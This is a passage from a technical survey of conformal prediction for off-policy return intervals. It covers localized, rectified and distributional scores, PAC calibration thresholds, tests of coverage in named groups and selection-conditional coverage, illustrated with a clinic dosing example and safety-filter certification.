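for almost every x̃. To see why, consider all the patients whose random centre lands on x̃. Their contexts follow the overall patient mix, reweighted by closeness to x̃. The clinic chose the kernel and therefore knows these weights exactly, so the coverage theorem for weighted conformal prediction applies. Averaging over x̃ gives marginal coverage.

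Suppose the only feature is age and the clinic uses a box kernel with a bandwidth of one year. The patients whose centre lands on 71 are between 70 and 72 years old, and coverage among them averages at least 90 percent. The guarantee is still an average over a neighbourhood, so it does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

The random centre is awkward to interpret, so Hore and Barber also bound coverage in ordinary regions of contexts. For a ball of radius r in d features, a box kernel with bandwidth h, and patients spread evenly over the ball, coverage is at least

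1 − α − [1 − (1 − 2h/r)^d].

The term in square brackets allows for patients near the edge of the ball, whose neighbours may lie outside it. The bandwidth has to be six weeks to limit this loss to 5 percentage points for a ten-year age range (r = 5 years). If the clinic's 999 calibration patients are spread evenly over a 50-year age range, a window of six weeks on either side contains about five patients. A finite interval needs nine patients, so most patients would get an infinite interval. With a one-year bandwidth, the window contains about 40 patients, but the bound guarantees only 50 percent coverage for the ten-year age range. The bound is a worst case, and coverage is usually far better if the distribution of errors changes gradually with age.

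Hore and Barber compared the uncorrected procedure, Guan's correction and their own method, which uses a random centre, in simulations with one feature and 2,000 calibration points. Guan's correction and the random-centre method always had the promised average coverage, while the uncorrected procedure was above or below target depending on the bandwidth. With a small bandwidth, all three adapted to the local noise, but their intervals were too wide at the extremes of the feature, where there were few neighbours. The random-centre method had less of this problem. With a large bandwidth, all three gave nearly constant widths.

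Randomization also means that two patients with identical contexts can get different intervals, and that one patient can get a different interval if the clinic runs the method again. The clinic therefore has to draw the centre once and keep it. If it redrew until the lower end of the interval was above the safety limit, the guarantee would no longer hold.

### How fast the records run out

The number of neighbours falls quickly as features are added. Suppose the 999 calibration patients are spread evenly across all combinations of feature values, and the window covers a fifth of each feature's range. The window contains about 200 patients with one feature, 40 with two and eight with three, and eight is too few for a finite 90 percent interval. To keep 40 neighbours with ten features, the window would have to cover 72 percent of each feature's range, so patients with little in common would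 count as similar.

A change of policy further reduces the effective amount of data. The argument for the random centre still holds if each episode's kernel weight is multiplied by its policy weight, because, given x̃, the product is proportional to how many times likelier the episode is for the new patient than in the records. With exact policy weights, the local guarantee then holds under the target policy. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) treats weighted and randomly localized methods as cases of one scheme, in which the analyst reveals part of the information about the data and works with the data's distribution given that part.

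In the earlier dosing example, the old policy chooses the higher dose 20 percent of the time and the new policy chooses it 50 percent of the time. When the weights are products of action probabilities, each decision where the policies differ reduces the effective sample size to about 64 percent of its previous value. The table shows the approximate effective sample size for different window sizes.

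| Episodes in the window | One decision | Four decisions | Twelve decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 (everyone) | 639 | 168 | 5 |
| 200 | 128 | 34 | 1 |
| 40 | 26 | 7 | below 1 |

A figure of 1 or less means a single episode would typically hold most of the weight. Weights on returns would lose much less, but they depend on an outcome model that would have to be accurate in each small neighbourhood.

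The return-interval methods of Taufiq and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Foffano and colleagues weight episodes for the change of policy but not for closeness to the new starting state, and their intervals adapt to that state only through the score. The same-stock baseline in the shop simulation comes closest to combining both kinds of weights, but it has no conformal correction.

Measuring closeness with fewer numbers is one way to keep enough neighbours. Guan's experiments use a distance that depends partly on the estimated spread of the errors, so patients count as closer when their estimated spreads are similar. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) reduces each image to two numbers, the classifier's confidence and a *trust score*. The trust score compares the image's distance to the nearest training image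 of a different class with its distance to the nearest one of the predicted class. Calibrating on these two numbers improved coverage across skin types in a set of clinical photographs, although the method had no information about skin type.

A clinic could similarly use the predicted spread of a patient's returns and the distance to the nearest records with the same treatment. The guarantee would then hold on average over patients with similar values of these two numbers, who may differ in other ways that affect coverage.

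### Rectified scores

Localization estimates a new threshold for each patient from a few neighbours. In *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) instead fit one model of how the threshold should vary, then calibrate in the usual way.

1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. On one part, use quantile regression to estimate τ(x), the 90th percentile of the score among patients with context x.
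3. On the other part, divide each score by τ(X) and find the usual threshold q for these rectified scores.
4. Include a return y if s(x, y) is at most q·τ(x).

If the original score is absolute error, the interval runs from f(x) − qτ(x) to f(x) + qτ(x). In the earlier example, an accurate τ would be 16 days for stable patients and 82 for volatile ones. The intervals would then match those from calibrating each group separately, without anyone having to define the groups.

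Average coverage is at least 90 percent however poor τ is, because the last two steps are split conformal prediction with a new score. Plassier and colleagues prove, under a smoothness condition, that coverage at a single context differs from 90 percent by roughly the error of τ at that context, measured as a probability. The common threshold adds a further error, which depends on the average error of τ and the number of calibration episodes.

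They demonstrate this with simulated data where the true τ is known, replacing more and more of it with random noise. The table shows coverage in the worst-covered tenth of contexts when the target is 90 percent.

| Share of noise in τ | Coverage in the worst tenth |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One third | 84% |
| Two thirds | 75% |
| All | 59% |

The marginal guarantee held in all four cases, so a check of average coverage would not have revealed the difference.

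Their main experiment tested three existing scores, each with and without rectification, on real datasets with several outcomes to predict at once. It used 2,048 calibration points. They measured *worst-slab coverage*, the lowest coverage found in any region that lies between two parallel planes in the feature space and contains at least a fifth of the data. Without rectification, the three scores fell short of the target on most datasets. Rectification improved worst-slab coverage on all of them.

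The median prediction set also shrank, but the average set grew. This fits the earlier finding that methods with the shortest average intervals tend to have more of their misses among volatile patients. The method of Gibbs and colleagues had competitive coverage in these tests but was 200 to 100,000 times slower.

*ReCIRC* (2026) extends rectification from misses to other kinds of loss. It also describes the ideal rectified score as the percentile of an episode's score among all episodes with the same context.

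For a new policy, τ has to describe scores under that policy. A clinic would therefore need importance weights in both the quantile regression and the final calibration, so the difficulty with Taufiq's third assumption applies here too.

### Limiting how uneven the misses are

All the methods so far aim for even coverage but guarantee only an average of some kind. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, put a limit on the unevenness itself. Let m(x) be the miss rate at context x. Marginal coverage requires the mean of m(X) to be at most α. A stronger requirement is that the *root mean square* be at most α:

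√E[m(X)²] ≤ α.

Squaring gives high miss rates extra weight, so a few badly covered patients use up much more of the allowance. The general L^k requirement is that the mean of m(X)^k be at most α^k. With k = 1 this is marginal coverage, and as k grows it approaches requiring a miss rate of at most α in every context.

The records usually contain only one return per context, which makes the square of m(x) hard to estimate. Lee and Ren therefore control a smoothed version, the average miss rate in a kernel neighbourhood around a random centre. Their method for k = 2 uses pairs of episodes.

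1. Divide the calibration episodes into pairs and draw a random centre for each pair.
2. Weight each pair by the product of its two episodes' closeness to that centre.
3. For a trial threshold t, find the weighted share of pairs in which both scores exceed t.
4. Use the smallest t for which this share, plus a small correction for the finite sample, is at most α².

When two episodes are drawn independently from the same neighbourhood, the probability that both are misses is the square of the local miss rate, so counting double misses estimates that square. The guarantee is exact for any distribution and any number of episodes, except for a normalizing constant that the method has to estimate. It holds on average over neighbourhood centres and calibration sets.

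This guarantee tightens the earlier limit on concentrated misses. If a share p of neighbourhoods all have miss rate m, the requirement implies p·m² ≤ α², so m is at most α/√p instead of α/p. At α = 0.1, a tenth of the neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of at most 32 percent, whereas marginal coverage allows 100 percent. At most 1 percent of neighbourhoods can have intervals that miss every return.

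But the method still uses one threshold for everybody, so it can raise coverage for the worst-covered patients only by widening all the intervals. In the example with stable and volatile patients, suppose the neighbourhoods separate the two groups and the score is the absolute error. The common half-width has to rise from 21 to 50 days. At that width, volatile patients get 68 percent coverage, while stable patients get intervals three times as wide as they need. Separate thresholds give 90 percent coverage in both groups with an average half-width of 23 days.

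In the paper's main simulation, the new method's benefit depended on the score. The feature was uniformly distributed from 0 to 10, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 for feature values up to 8 and 5 for higher values, and the target coverage was 80 percent. When the score was the absolute error of a linear regression, ordinary split conformal prediction had high miss rates for a subset of contexts. With a correct mean, split conformal prediction would miss about 72 percent of returns with feature values above 8. The new method reduced miss rates for most contexts by using wider intervals. With a quantile-based score from a random forest, the two methods gave similar intervals because miss rates already varied little across contexts.

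In another simulation with ten features, the smoothed miss rates stayed close to the target, but the miss rates at individual contexts varied more. The features ranged from 0 to 5 and the smallest bandwidth was 5, so each neighbourhood included a large part of the population.

Lee and Ren recommend k = 2 in practice, because larger values need many more records to give intervals of useful width. Their guarantee holds for new episodes from the same distribution as the records, so it does not cover a change of policy.

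### Scores from a learned return distribution

If a model estimates the whole distribution of returns for each context, that distribution can supply the score. Let F̂(y given x) be the estimated probability that a patient with context x has a return of at most y. The score is the distance of the return's estimated percentile from the middle:

s(x, y) = |F̂(y given x) − ½|.

If the estimate is exact and returns are continuous, the percentile is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 for every patient. The scores then have the same distribution in every context, so one threshold gives the same coverage everywhere. At α = 0.1, the threshold would be 0.45 and the interval would run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the estimated distributions are too narrow, calibration raises the threshold, perhaps to 0.47, which widens the interval to run from the 3rd to the 97th percentile. Chernozhukov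 and co-authors introduced this approach in 2021 as distributional conformal prediction.

This method moves every interval to the same percentiles, so it adds more days where the estimated spread is larger, while conformalized quantile regression adds the same number of days to every interval. The difference can be small. If the model again estimates the volatile patients' spread at half its true size, their coverage is 63 percent, compared with 61 percent before.

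Conformal calibration is still worth having. Taufiq and colleagues tested intervals taken directly from an estimated outcome model, without the conformal step, with a target of 90 percent coverage. In their synthetic experiment, coverage fell from 90 to 87 percent as the policies became more different. On the website-ranking data, it was between 96 and 99 percent.

Distributional reinforcement learning trains models to predict the distribution of returns from each state. Gan and co-authors build on such models, but their absolute-error score does not adjust for how the spread of returns differs between states. The percentile score would be a natural replacement, although the learned distribution would have to be accurate for the target policy, and the clinic has to learn it from records of the behaviour policy.

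Dai, Wu and Politis (2026), in *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, extend the percentile score to one long series whose successive observations depend on each other. The series must be a *Markov process*, meaning that the next value depends only on a fixed number of recent values. They use a kernel method to estimate the distribution of the next value given those recent values, then convert each observation to its percentile in that estimated distribution. If the estimated distribution were the true one, these percentiles would be independent and evenly distributed, so conformal prediction could treat them like separate patients.

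The method's average coverage provably differs from the target by at most an explicit error that shrinks as the series grows, and its coverage given the most recent values provably converges to the target. Both results assume that the series is stationary, meaning its behaviour does not change over time, and that its values are bounded and have smooth distributions. The method therefore has no exact guarantee even for average coverage, unlike split conformal prediction with exchangeable data.

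The error bound is also very loose. It includes an unspecified constant, but even if that constant were 1, the main term would exceed 100 percent at 1,000 observations of a series with one step of memory and would not fall below 5 percentage points until about 160 million observations.

The method predicts the next value of a series that continues as before, so its guarantees do not apply to the total reward over an episode or to a new policy. A clinic that calibrates on whole patient-years does not need the method to deal with dependence. It is more relevant to an operator whose data come from a single continuous run, such as a machine that never restarts.

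## How coverage depends on the calibration data and how to test it by group

Marginal coverage is an average over both calibration sets and patients, but a clinic has only one calibration set. If the threshold q computed from that set is too low by chance, every patient's interval is too narrow, even if coverage is the same for all patients.

### The coverage that one clinic gets

Suppose for now that the policy stays the same, episodes are independent draws from one population, and no two scores are equal. Let F(s) be the probability that a new patient's score is at most s. The clinic's actual coverage is F(q), and we can derive its distribution over possible calibration sets in three steps.

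1. Applying F to the n calibration scores gives n independent numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores.
2. The threshold q is the k-th smallest score, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so F(q) is the k-th smallest of these n numbers.
3. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution. Writing l = ⌊(n+1)α⌋, we have k = n+1−l, so coverage follows a Beta(n+1−l, l) distribution.

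The mean of this distribution is 1 − l/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail determines how often a clinic draws a calibration set that gives low coverage. The standard deviation is close to √(α(1−α)/n), which at α = 0.1 is about 3.0 percentage points for n = 100 and 0.95 for n = 1,000.

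With 999 calibration episodes, the clinic has a 49 percent chance of coverage below 90 percent and a 5 percent chance of coverage below about 88.4 percent. Calibrating each group separately makes coverage vary more, because each threshold is then computed from fewer episodes. A group with the minimum of nine episodes has a 13 percent chance of coverage below 80 percent.

### Choosing a stricter threshold

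A clinic can ask for a stronger guarantee, that coverage will be at least 90 percent in 95 percent of calibration sets. Statisticians call this kind of two-level guarantee *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

Coverage is below 90 percent exactly when q lies below the true 90th percentile of the scores. If q is the k-th smallest score, this happens when at most n − k calibration scores exceed that percentile. Each score does so with probability 0.1, independently of the others, so

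P(coverage < 1 − α) = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ n − k),

where Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability α. The clinic takes the smallest k for which this probability is at most 5 percent.

| Calibration episodes | Standard deviation of coverage (points) | Chance of coverage below 85% | Usual threshold | Threshold for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 20% | 10th score | none |
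| 50 | 4.1 | 11% | 46th | 49th |
| 100 | 3.0 | 6% | 91st | 96th |
| 200 | 2.1 | 1.5% | 181st | 188th |
| 999 | 0.95 | below 0.1% | 900th | 915th |

With 999 episodes, the extra confidence means using the 915th score instead of the 900th, which widens the interval from 45 to about 47 days on each side of the prediction if the errors are normal. With 100 episodes, the interval becomes about a fifth wider. The extra confidence requires at least 29 calibration episodes, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

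A clinic can use the same law to work out how many episodes to collect. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does this calculation for predictions of which states a control system can reach. With the ordinary 90 percent threshold, the clinic needs about 650 episodes to be 95 percent confident that coverage is at least 88 percent.

Duchi replaces the binomial probability with a standard inequality for sums of independent variables, which gives a formula that needs no table. At n = 999, the formula limits the shortfall in coverage to 2.8 points with 95 percent confidence, while the exact law limits it to 1.6 points. The exact law is better for an ordinary clinic, but Duchi's argument also works for weighted records, where no exact law is available.

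### Misses that share a threshold

Even when patients are independent, their misses are correlated, because all their intervals use the same threshold q. If the first patient's return falls outside its interval, that is slight evidence that q is too low, so a miss for the second patient becomes slightly more likely. Under the Beta law, the correlation between any two patients' misses is 1/(n+2).

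With 999 calibration episodes, the correlation between two patients' misses is only 0.001, but its effect grows with the number of patients. Among 10,000 future patients, the clinic should expect about 1,000 misses. The standard deviation of that count is 99 because the patients share a threshold, compared with 30 if the misses were independent. Treating more patients doesn't remove the error that comes from the calibration set, so the clinic's miss rate may settle above or below 10 percent.

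*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the beta-binomial distribution to give ranges for the number of errors in a future window of fixed length. A hospital that plans staffing around the expected number of errors would need these ranges because binomial ones are too narrow.

### The objection from small samples

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual guarantee misleads doctors about small calibration sets, because it holds for a set of any size and so suggests that size hardly matters. The guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so in practice it describes a hospital that recalibrates on fresh data before each round of predictions, while hospitals actually calibrate once or rarely.

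An experiment tested this on microscope images of colon tissue, with nine tissue types and a 90 percent target. With calibration sets of 10 images, 19 percent of the sets gave coverage below 85 percent. With sets of 200 images, reportedly none did. The Beta law predicts 19.7 and 1.5 percent, so it explains the shortfalls without any further defect in the method.

The stricter threshold gives 95 percent confidence with 100 episodes and makes the intervals moderately wider, so Kladny and colleagues are too pessimistic when they say that guarantees for a single calibration set become useful only when the set is very large. They exempt PAC methods from their criticism, and split conformal prediction with a stricter threshold is a PAC method. *Conformal Tradeoffs* develops the idea of a stricter threshold for yes-or-no predictions. The user states a target and a confidence level, and the method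 inverts the Beta law to find the least conservative threshold that meets both.

They are right about very small sets, though. With 10 episodes, even setting the threshold at the largest score gives 90 percent coverage with just 65 percent confidence, and only an infinite threshold can improve on that.

### Counting violations directly

Sometimes an operator wants the probability of a violation rather than an interval for the return. If the operator can run the policy, they can compute a binomial confidence interval for that probability. If k of N independent runs end in a violation, the one-sided 95 percent *Clopper–Pearson* upper limit is the violation rate b at which P(Bin(N, b) ≤ k) equals 5 percent. For example, no violations in 29 runs gives an upper limit of 9.8 percent.

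This closely resembles the formula for a stricter threshold. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that three control-engineering papers from 2024 confused the two. Those papers used Vovk's theorem on calibration-conditional coverage to certify that a system is safe.

Coppola and Mazo's counterexample has two calibration runs, each scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The rule predicts "safe" unless both runs were violations, in which case it predicts "safe or unsafe". By Vovk's theorem, for any E fixed in advance, the prediction has coverage of at least 1 − E with probability at least E². If the true violation rate b is larger than E, the prediction "safe" always has coverage below 1 − E, and the theorem holds only because the rule gives the uninformative answer "safe or unsafe" with probability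 b². Someone who sees the prediction "safe" therefore cannot conclude from the theorem that b is probably at most E. Coppola and Mazo add that the operator must fix both levels before looking at the calibration data, and they fault one of the three papers for deriving the levels from that data.

### A certificate for a safety filter

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) certify a controller over random starting states. Their simulated car must overtake one vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. An ordinary controller drives the car until a *safety filter* flags the next state as too dangerous, then a learned safe controller takes over.

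The method uses conformal prediction twice. The first stage uses 10,000 calibration states to measure how far the filter's learned estimate of safety exceeds the safety that the safe controller achieves. The filter subtracts a high quantile of this error from its estimate before deciding whether to switch to the safe controller. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this correction changes when the car switches, and therefore which states it visits, so the calibration states may no longer be exchangeable with later ones.

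The second stage avoids this problem by testing the finished policy. It draws N starting states, runs the policy from each and counts the failures k. By the paper's theorem, the probability of a safe run has a Beta(N−k, k+1) distribution.

The proof sets α to (k+1)/(N+1), which depends on the observed failures. Coppola and Mazo criticise the same kind of step in the earlier paper, although they do not discuss this one. The Beta law describes the coverage of a rule whose level was fixed in advance, whereas here the probability of a safe run is fixed and k is random.

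The curve's 5th percentile is still usable as a lower limit because it equals the Clopper–Pearson lower limit, whose validity doesn't depend on the curve. The 95th percentile is not usable as an upper limit, because after N runs with no failures it is below 100 percent and so excludes a perfectly safe policy, which would always produce that result.

In 50 test runs, the ordinary controller alone failed 46 percent of the time. Five individual filters reduced this to between 2 and 22 percent, and a filter combining all five failed in two runs, or 4 percent. Two failures in 50 give a 95 percent lower confidence limit of about 88 percent for the probability of a safe run.

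Such a certificate averages over starting states, as marginal coverage does, so a 4 percent failure rate could mean that the policy always fails from one state in 25. The method also needs runs of the new policy, which are easy to get in a simulator but which the clinic does not have.

### Calibration sets with importance weights

Taufiq and colleagues introduced weighted return intervals in 2022 but left coverage for a single calibration set as an open problem. Wan and colleagues solved it for episodes with one decision by selecting records instead of weighting them.

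1. For each record, compute the probability of the recorded action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Let B be the largest value this ratio can take.
2. Keep the record with probability equal to its ratio divided by B. The records kept are independent draws from the population under the target policy.
3. Fit the quantile model on some of these records and calibrate on the rest, using the stricter binomial threshold.

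If the clinic knows the behaviour policy, the PAC guarantee is exact at any sample size and needs no model of outcomes. In the dosing example, the ratio is 2.5 for the higher dose and 0.625 for the standard dose, so the clinic keeps every higher-dose record and a quarter of the standard-dose records, or 40 percent overall. About 400 of the 999 calibration records remain, and the threshold is the 371st smallest score. Applying the same selection to whole courses of twelve decisions would keep only one record in 60,000.

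The share of records that selection discards depends on the single largest ratio, even if very few patients have it. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the ordinary weighted threshold can do better than selection. In one of its examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05 percent of the records but about 1 percent of future cases. The largest weight is 21, so selection would discard 95 percent of the records to correct for a change in this small subgroup.

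Pournaderi's proof extends Duchi's argument. If coverage falls short by more than γ, the threshold must lie below a fixed percentile of the scores, and a weighted sum over the calibration records must exceed its mean by at least γ. A single inequality bounds the probability of such an excess. Pournaderi states the result for the case where the mix of contexts changes but the distribution of outcomes in each context stays the same. But the proof uses only the fact that weighting turns averages over the old population into averages over the new one, so it also applies to a change of policy when the weights are exact.

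For large n, the variance of the clinic's coverage is approximately

[α²·E(w²) + (1 − 2α)·M] / n,

where E(w²) is the mean squared weight in the records, and M is the average over target episodes of the weight for misses and zero for covered episodes. If weights and misses are unrelated, this reduces to α(1−α) divided by the effective sample size. Otherwise the spread depends on where the misses fall. In the earlier example with 950 weights of 0.1 and 50 of 18.1, the standard deviation is 3.8 points if weights and misses are unrelated. It is 4.0 points if all the misses have the large weight, but only 1.6 if as many as possible have the small one, because the clinic then has plenty of records like the ones it misses.

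A clinic can raise the level of the weighted quantile to get a PAC guarantee, but this takes many records. For 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence and a largest weight of 4, a general version of Pournaderi's bound gives a finite threshold only with at least about 1,100 calibration records. Part of this requirement is unavoidable, because Pournaderi proves that for any rule with a single threshold, some distribution of scores makes coverage deviate from its target by an amount of order √(α(1−α)·E(w²)/n).

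Using estimated weights raises the bound on the miss rate by at most Δ_w, the same limit as for marginal coverage. The increase is often much smaller, because weight errors that are unrelated to the scores do not contribute to it.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives large-sample results for estimated weights and for very uneven ones. If the clinic estimates the weights with a parametric model, it can measure the resulting spread by resampling its records, as long as it re-estimates the weights each time. If E(w²) is infinite, coverage approaches its target more slowly than the usual 1/√n rate. In one such case the error shrinks as 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as many records instead of four.

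### Testing coverage in a named group

None of this shows whether coverage is uneven across patients. To test that, the clinic needs a third set of episodes, used for neither fitting nor calibration. The calibration episodes can't be used for this check because about 90 percent of them lie inside their own intervals by construction.

Once the intervals are fixed, the number of misses among independent test episodes from one group is binomial, so Clopper–Pearson limits on the group's coverage are exact. *Conformal Tradeoffs* likewise recommends using one set of data to fix the rule and another to audit it. In the Alzheimer's audit, the intervals covered 33 of 40 visits for the patients with the most severe dementia. If those visits were independent, the 95 percent limits on coverage run from 67 to 93 percent.

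How many episodes would settle such a case? Suppose the clinic wants at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when a group's coverage is 90 percent, and an 80 percent chance of raising the alarm when it is 80 percent. The normal approximation gives

m ≈ [(1.645·√(0.1·0.9) + 0.842·√(0.2·0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 69,

so about 70 episodes. The exact binomial test needs 78, because the number of misses that triggers the alarm has to be a whole number. With 70 episodes, the clinic raises the alarm at 12 or more misses and detects 80 percent coverage about 77 percent of the time. Telling 85 from 90 percent takes about 250 episodes. For a group with a twentieth of the patients, 70 episodes in the group means about 1,400 test episodes overall.

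Coverage can also be low in one group because the threshold, by chance, makes the intervals too narrow for everyone. Comparing the group's coverage with the clinic's overall test coverage helps distinguish this from a problem specific to the group.

If the test episodes come from the old policy, the clinic has to weight them too. As a rough rule, the clinic needs more test episodes as the effective sample size shrinks. The table uses the dosing example, with factors of 64 percent per decision for weighting and 40 percent for selection.

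| Decisions per episode | Episodes needed with weights | Episodes needed with selection |
|---|---|---|
| None that differ | 70 | 70 |
| One | 110 | 175 |
| Four | 420 | 2,700 |
| Twelve | 15,000 | 4.2 million |

The figures for weighting assume that an episode's weight is unrelated to whether its return falls outside the interval, and weighting makes the binomial limits only approximate. Selecting episodes instead keeps the limits exact if the clinic knows the behaviour policy, but no clinic has enough records to do this for episodes with twelve decisions.

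A more serious problem is that weighted tests can miss errors in the weights. If the clinic tests with the same wrong weights it used for calibration, it checks coverage in the wrong population, and the intervals will probably pass. The clinic needs outside evidence to detect the error, such as known action probabilities or a small trial of the new policy.

### Searching for the worst group

Testing many groups produces false alarms. If coverage is exactly 90 percent in every group and the clinic runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent level by the 20 tests and runs each at 0.25 percent. It also works when groups overlap, but it raises the number of episodes needed in each group from about 70 to about 140.

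A computer search over all regions of the feature space is harder to correct, because it compares a huge number of overlapping groups and picks the one with the lowest coverage. The result can be misleading. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with eight features, only one of which affected the noise. The intervals were built from the true quantiles, so coverage was exactly 90 percent in every context. With 1,500 test episodes, a worst-slab search like the one Plassier and co-authors used still gave a coverage of 79 percent. It gave 74 percent for ordinary conformal intervals, whose coverage really was uneven. The search was still unreliable for the exact intervals at 50,000 episodes.

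The clinic can avoid this by searching for a group in one half of the test data and measuring that group's coverage in the other half. The binomial limits are then valid again, because the second half is used for a single test of a group chosen in advance. However, each step has only half the data.

### Predicting the misses

Braun and colleagues propose a different test, the *excess risk of the target coverage* (ERT). If every context has 90 percent coverage, nothing known at the start of an episode helps to predict whether its interval will miss. So if a classifier predicts misses better than a constant forecast of 90 percent coverage, coverage must be uneven.

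The version they recommend works as follows.

1. Record for each test episode whether its interval covered the return.
2. Divide the episodes into, say, five parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to estimate the probability of coverage from the context.
3. Where the classifier estimates coverage above 90 percent, score +0.1 if the interval covered the return and −0.9 if it missed. Where it estimates less than 90 percent, reverse the signs.
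4. Average the scores over all episodes.

With a perfect classifier, the expected average is the mean absolute difference between coverage in each context and 90 percent. In the earlier example with stable and volatile patients, it would be about 0.115 for the common interval. A worse classifier can only lower the expected average, so only sampling error can make the result too high.

On the simulated data with eight features, ERT gave 0.091 for the ordinary intervals, close to the true value of 0.098, and −0.005 for the perfect ones. A common alternative clusters the contexts and averages the gaps between each cluster's coverage and the target. It gave 0.016 and 0.014, which hardly differ. The choice of classifier also matters. On eight real datasets, clustering recovered on average 34 percent of the largest value that any method found, compared with 69 percent for LightGBM, a fast method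 based on decision trees.

ERT can also count only the contexts with too little coverage, which are the ones that matter for safety. But a value near zero doesn't show that coverage is even, because the classifier may be too weak or the records may lack the relevant feature. ERT also averages over contexts, so it can miss a small group. If the intervals miss every return for 1 percent of patients, that group adds only 0.009 to the result, and with 1,500 test episodes the estimate varies by about 0.008 by chance. A clinic worried about a particular small group still has to collect enough episodes from that group to test it directly.

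## What the interval allows one to claim before deployment

A clinic that has return intervals for a new dosing rule will probably use them to decide which patients get it. The usual procedure is to run the rule only for patients whose interval lies on the safe side of the limit, which here means that the lower end L(x) is at least c = 200 days in range. We call such a context *certified*.

The coverage theorem limits the harm this procedure can do. If a certified patient has a violation, then Y < c ≤ L(X), so the return lies below the interval. Every violation in a certified context is therefore also a miss, which gives

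P(X is certified and Y < c) ≤ P(Y ∉ C(X)) ≤ α.

If 1,000 patients arrive, the clinic should expect at most 100 of them to go onto the new rule and have an unsafe year. This bound holds however the interval's misses are distributed among patients.

A doctor about to start a certified patient on the rule needs a different number, the violation rate among certified patients. If the clinic certifies a share s of all patients, the same division as in the α/p ceiling for groups gives

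P(Y < c given X is certified) ≤ α/s.

When the clinic certifies a fifth of its patients, up to half of those patients may have unsafe years.

The double-quantile score limits misses below the interval to 5 percent. If a fifth of cases are certified, this halves the bound on the share of them that fall below their intervals, from 50 percent to 25 percent. Estimating the weights raises the bound. With the weight error of 0.058 from the dosing example, the bound under the usual score is (0.1 + 0.058)/0.2, or 79 percent.

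The clinic could also lower α. To guarantee a violation rate of at most 10 percent when a fifth of patients are certified, it would have to cap low-side misses at 2 percent of all patients. But that widens the intervals, so fewer patients qualify and the bound loosens again.

### Why selection makes errors more likely

The bound is a worst case, but certification tends to pick out patients whose intervals are wrong. Suppose patients' expected returns have a mean of 210 days and a standard deviation of 10. The model's errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of 20 days, and each patient's actual return for the year varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 20 days. If all three are normal and independent, 90 percent intervals extend about 47 days on each side of the prediction. The clinic therefore certifies patients with predictions above 247 days, about 5 percent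 of all patients.

About 19 percent of these certified patients end the year below 200 days. That is lower than the 33 percent among all patients, but almost four times the 5 percent of returns that fall below their intervals overall. A patient predicted to have 250 days is usually a fairly ordinary patient whom the model has overrated, and whose expected return is about 218 days.

In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) found a much larger effect in drug screening. Only 3 percent of the molecules in their dataset were active against an HIV target. They computed conformal prediction sets and selected every molecule whose set contained only "active". About 80 percent of the selected molecules were inactive at 90 percent coverage, and more than 35 percent were inactive even at 99 percent coverage.

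Average coverage was almost exactly on target throughout. About 90 percent of the sets at the first level, and 99 percent at the second, contained both answers and so could not miss. The selected share s was therefore about α at each level, which makes α/s about 100 percent.

### Controlling the error rate among approved patients

Jin and Candès propose testing, for each new patient, the hypothesis that the return will be unsafe. In the version that Jin and Ren (2024) use in *Confidence on the Focal*, the p-value is

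p = (1 + number of unsafe calibration episodes that looked at least as promising) / (n + 1).

If four of the 999 calibration patients had unsafe years despite predictions at least as high as the new patient's, p is 0.005.

For a batch of m patients, the clinic then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and approves the k patients with the smallest p-values. On average over batches, the fraction of approved patients who have unsafe years is at most q, counting a batch without approvals as zero. With 100 patients and q = 0.1, five p-values of 0.005 or less are enough for the clinic to approve those five patients.

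This works only for batches. With one patient at a time, the procedure approves anyone whose p-value is at most q, and the guarantee becomes P(approved and unsafe) ≤ q, which bounds the same joint probability as before. Jin and Ren make the equivalent point about the *false coverage rate*, the expected fraction of selected cases whose intervals miss the true outcome.

They aim instead for *selection-conditional coverage*, which is coverage of at least 1 − α given that the clinic selected the patient. Calibrating on certified patients alone is almost right, but the certification threshold comes from the calibration returns, so these patients are not a group fixed in advance. Jin and Ren's method deals with this by swapping patients:

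1. Certify patients with ordinary intervals, as before.
2. For a certified patient and a candidate return y, imagine exchanging that patient with each calibration patient in turn. Keep the calibration patient if the procedure would have certified them in the new patient's place.
3. Compute the usual threshold from the scores of the patients kept, and include y in a second interval if its score is at most that threshold.

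If the clinic certified the new patient, that patient is equally likely to be any of the patients who would have been certified in the same position. The usual ranking argument therefore applies to this smaller set. If the method keeps about 200 patients and there are no ties, coverage among certified patients is between 90 and about 90.5 percent.

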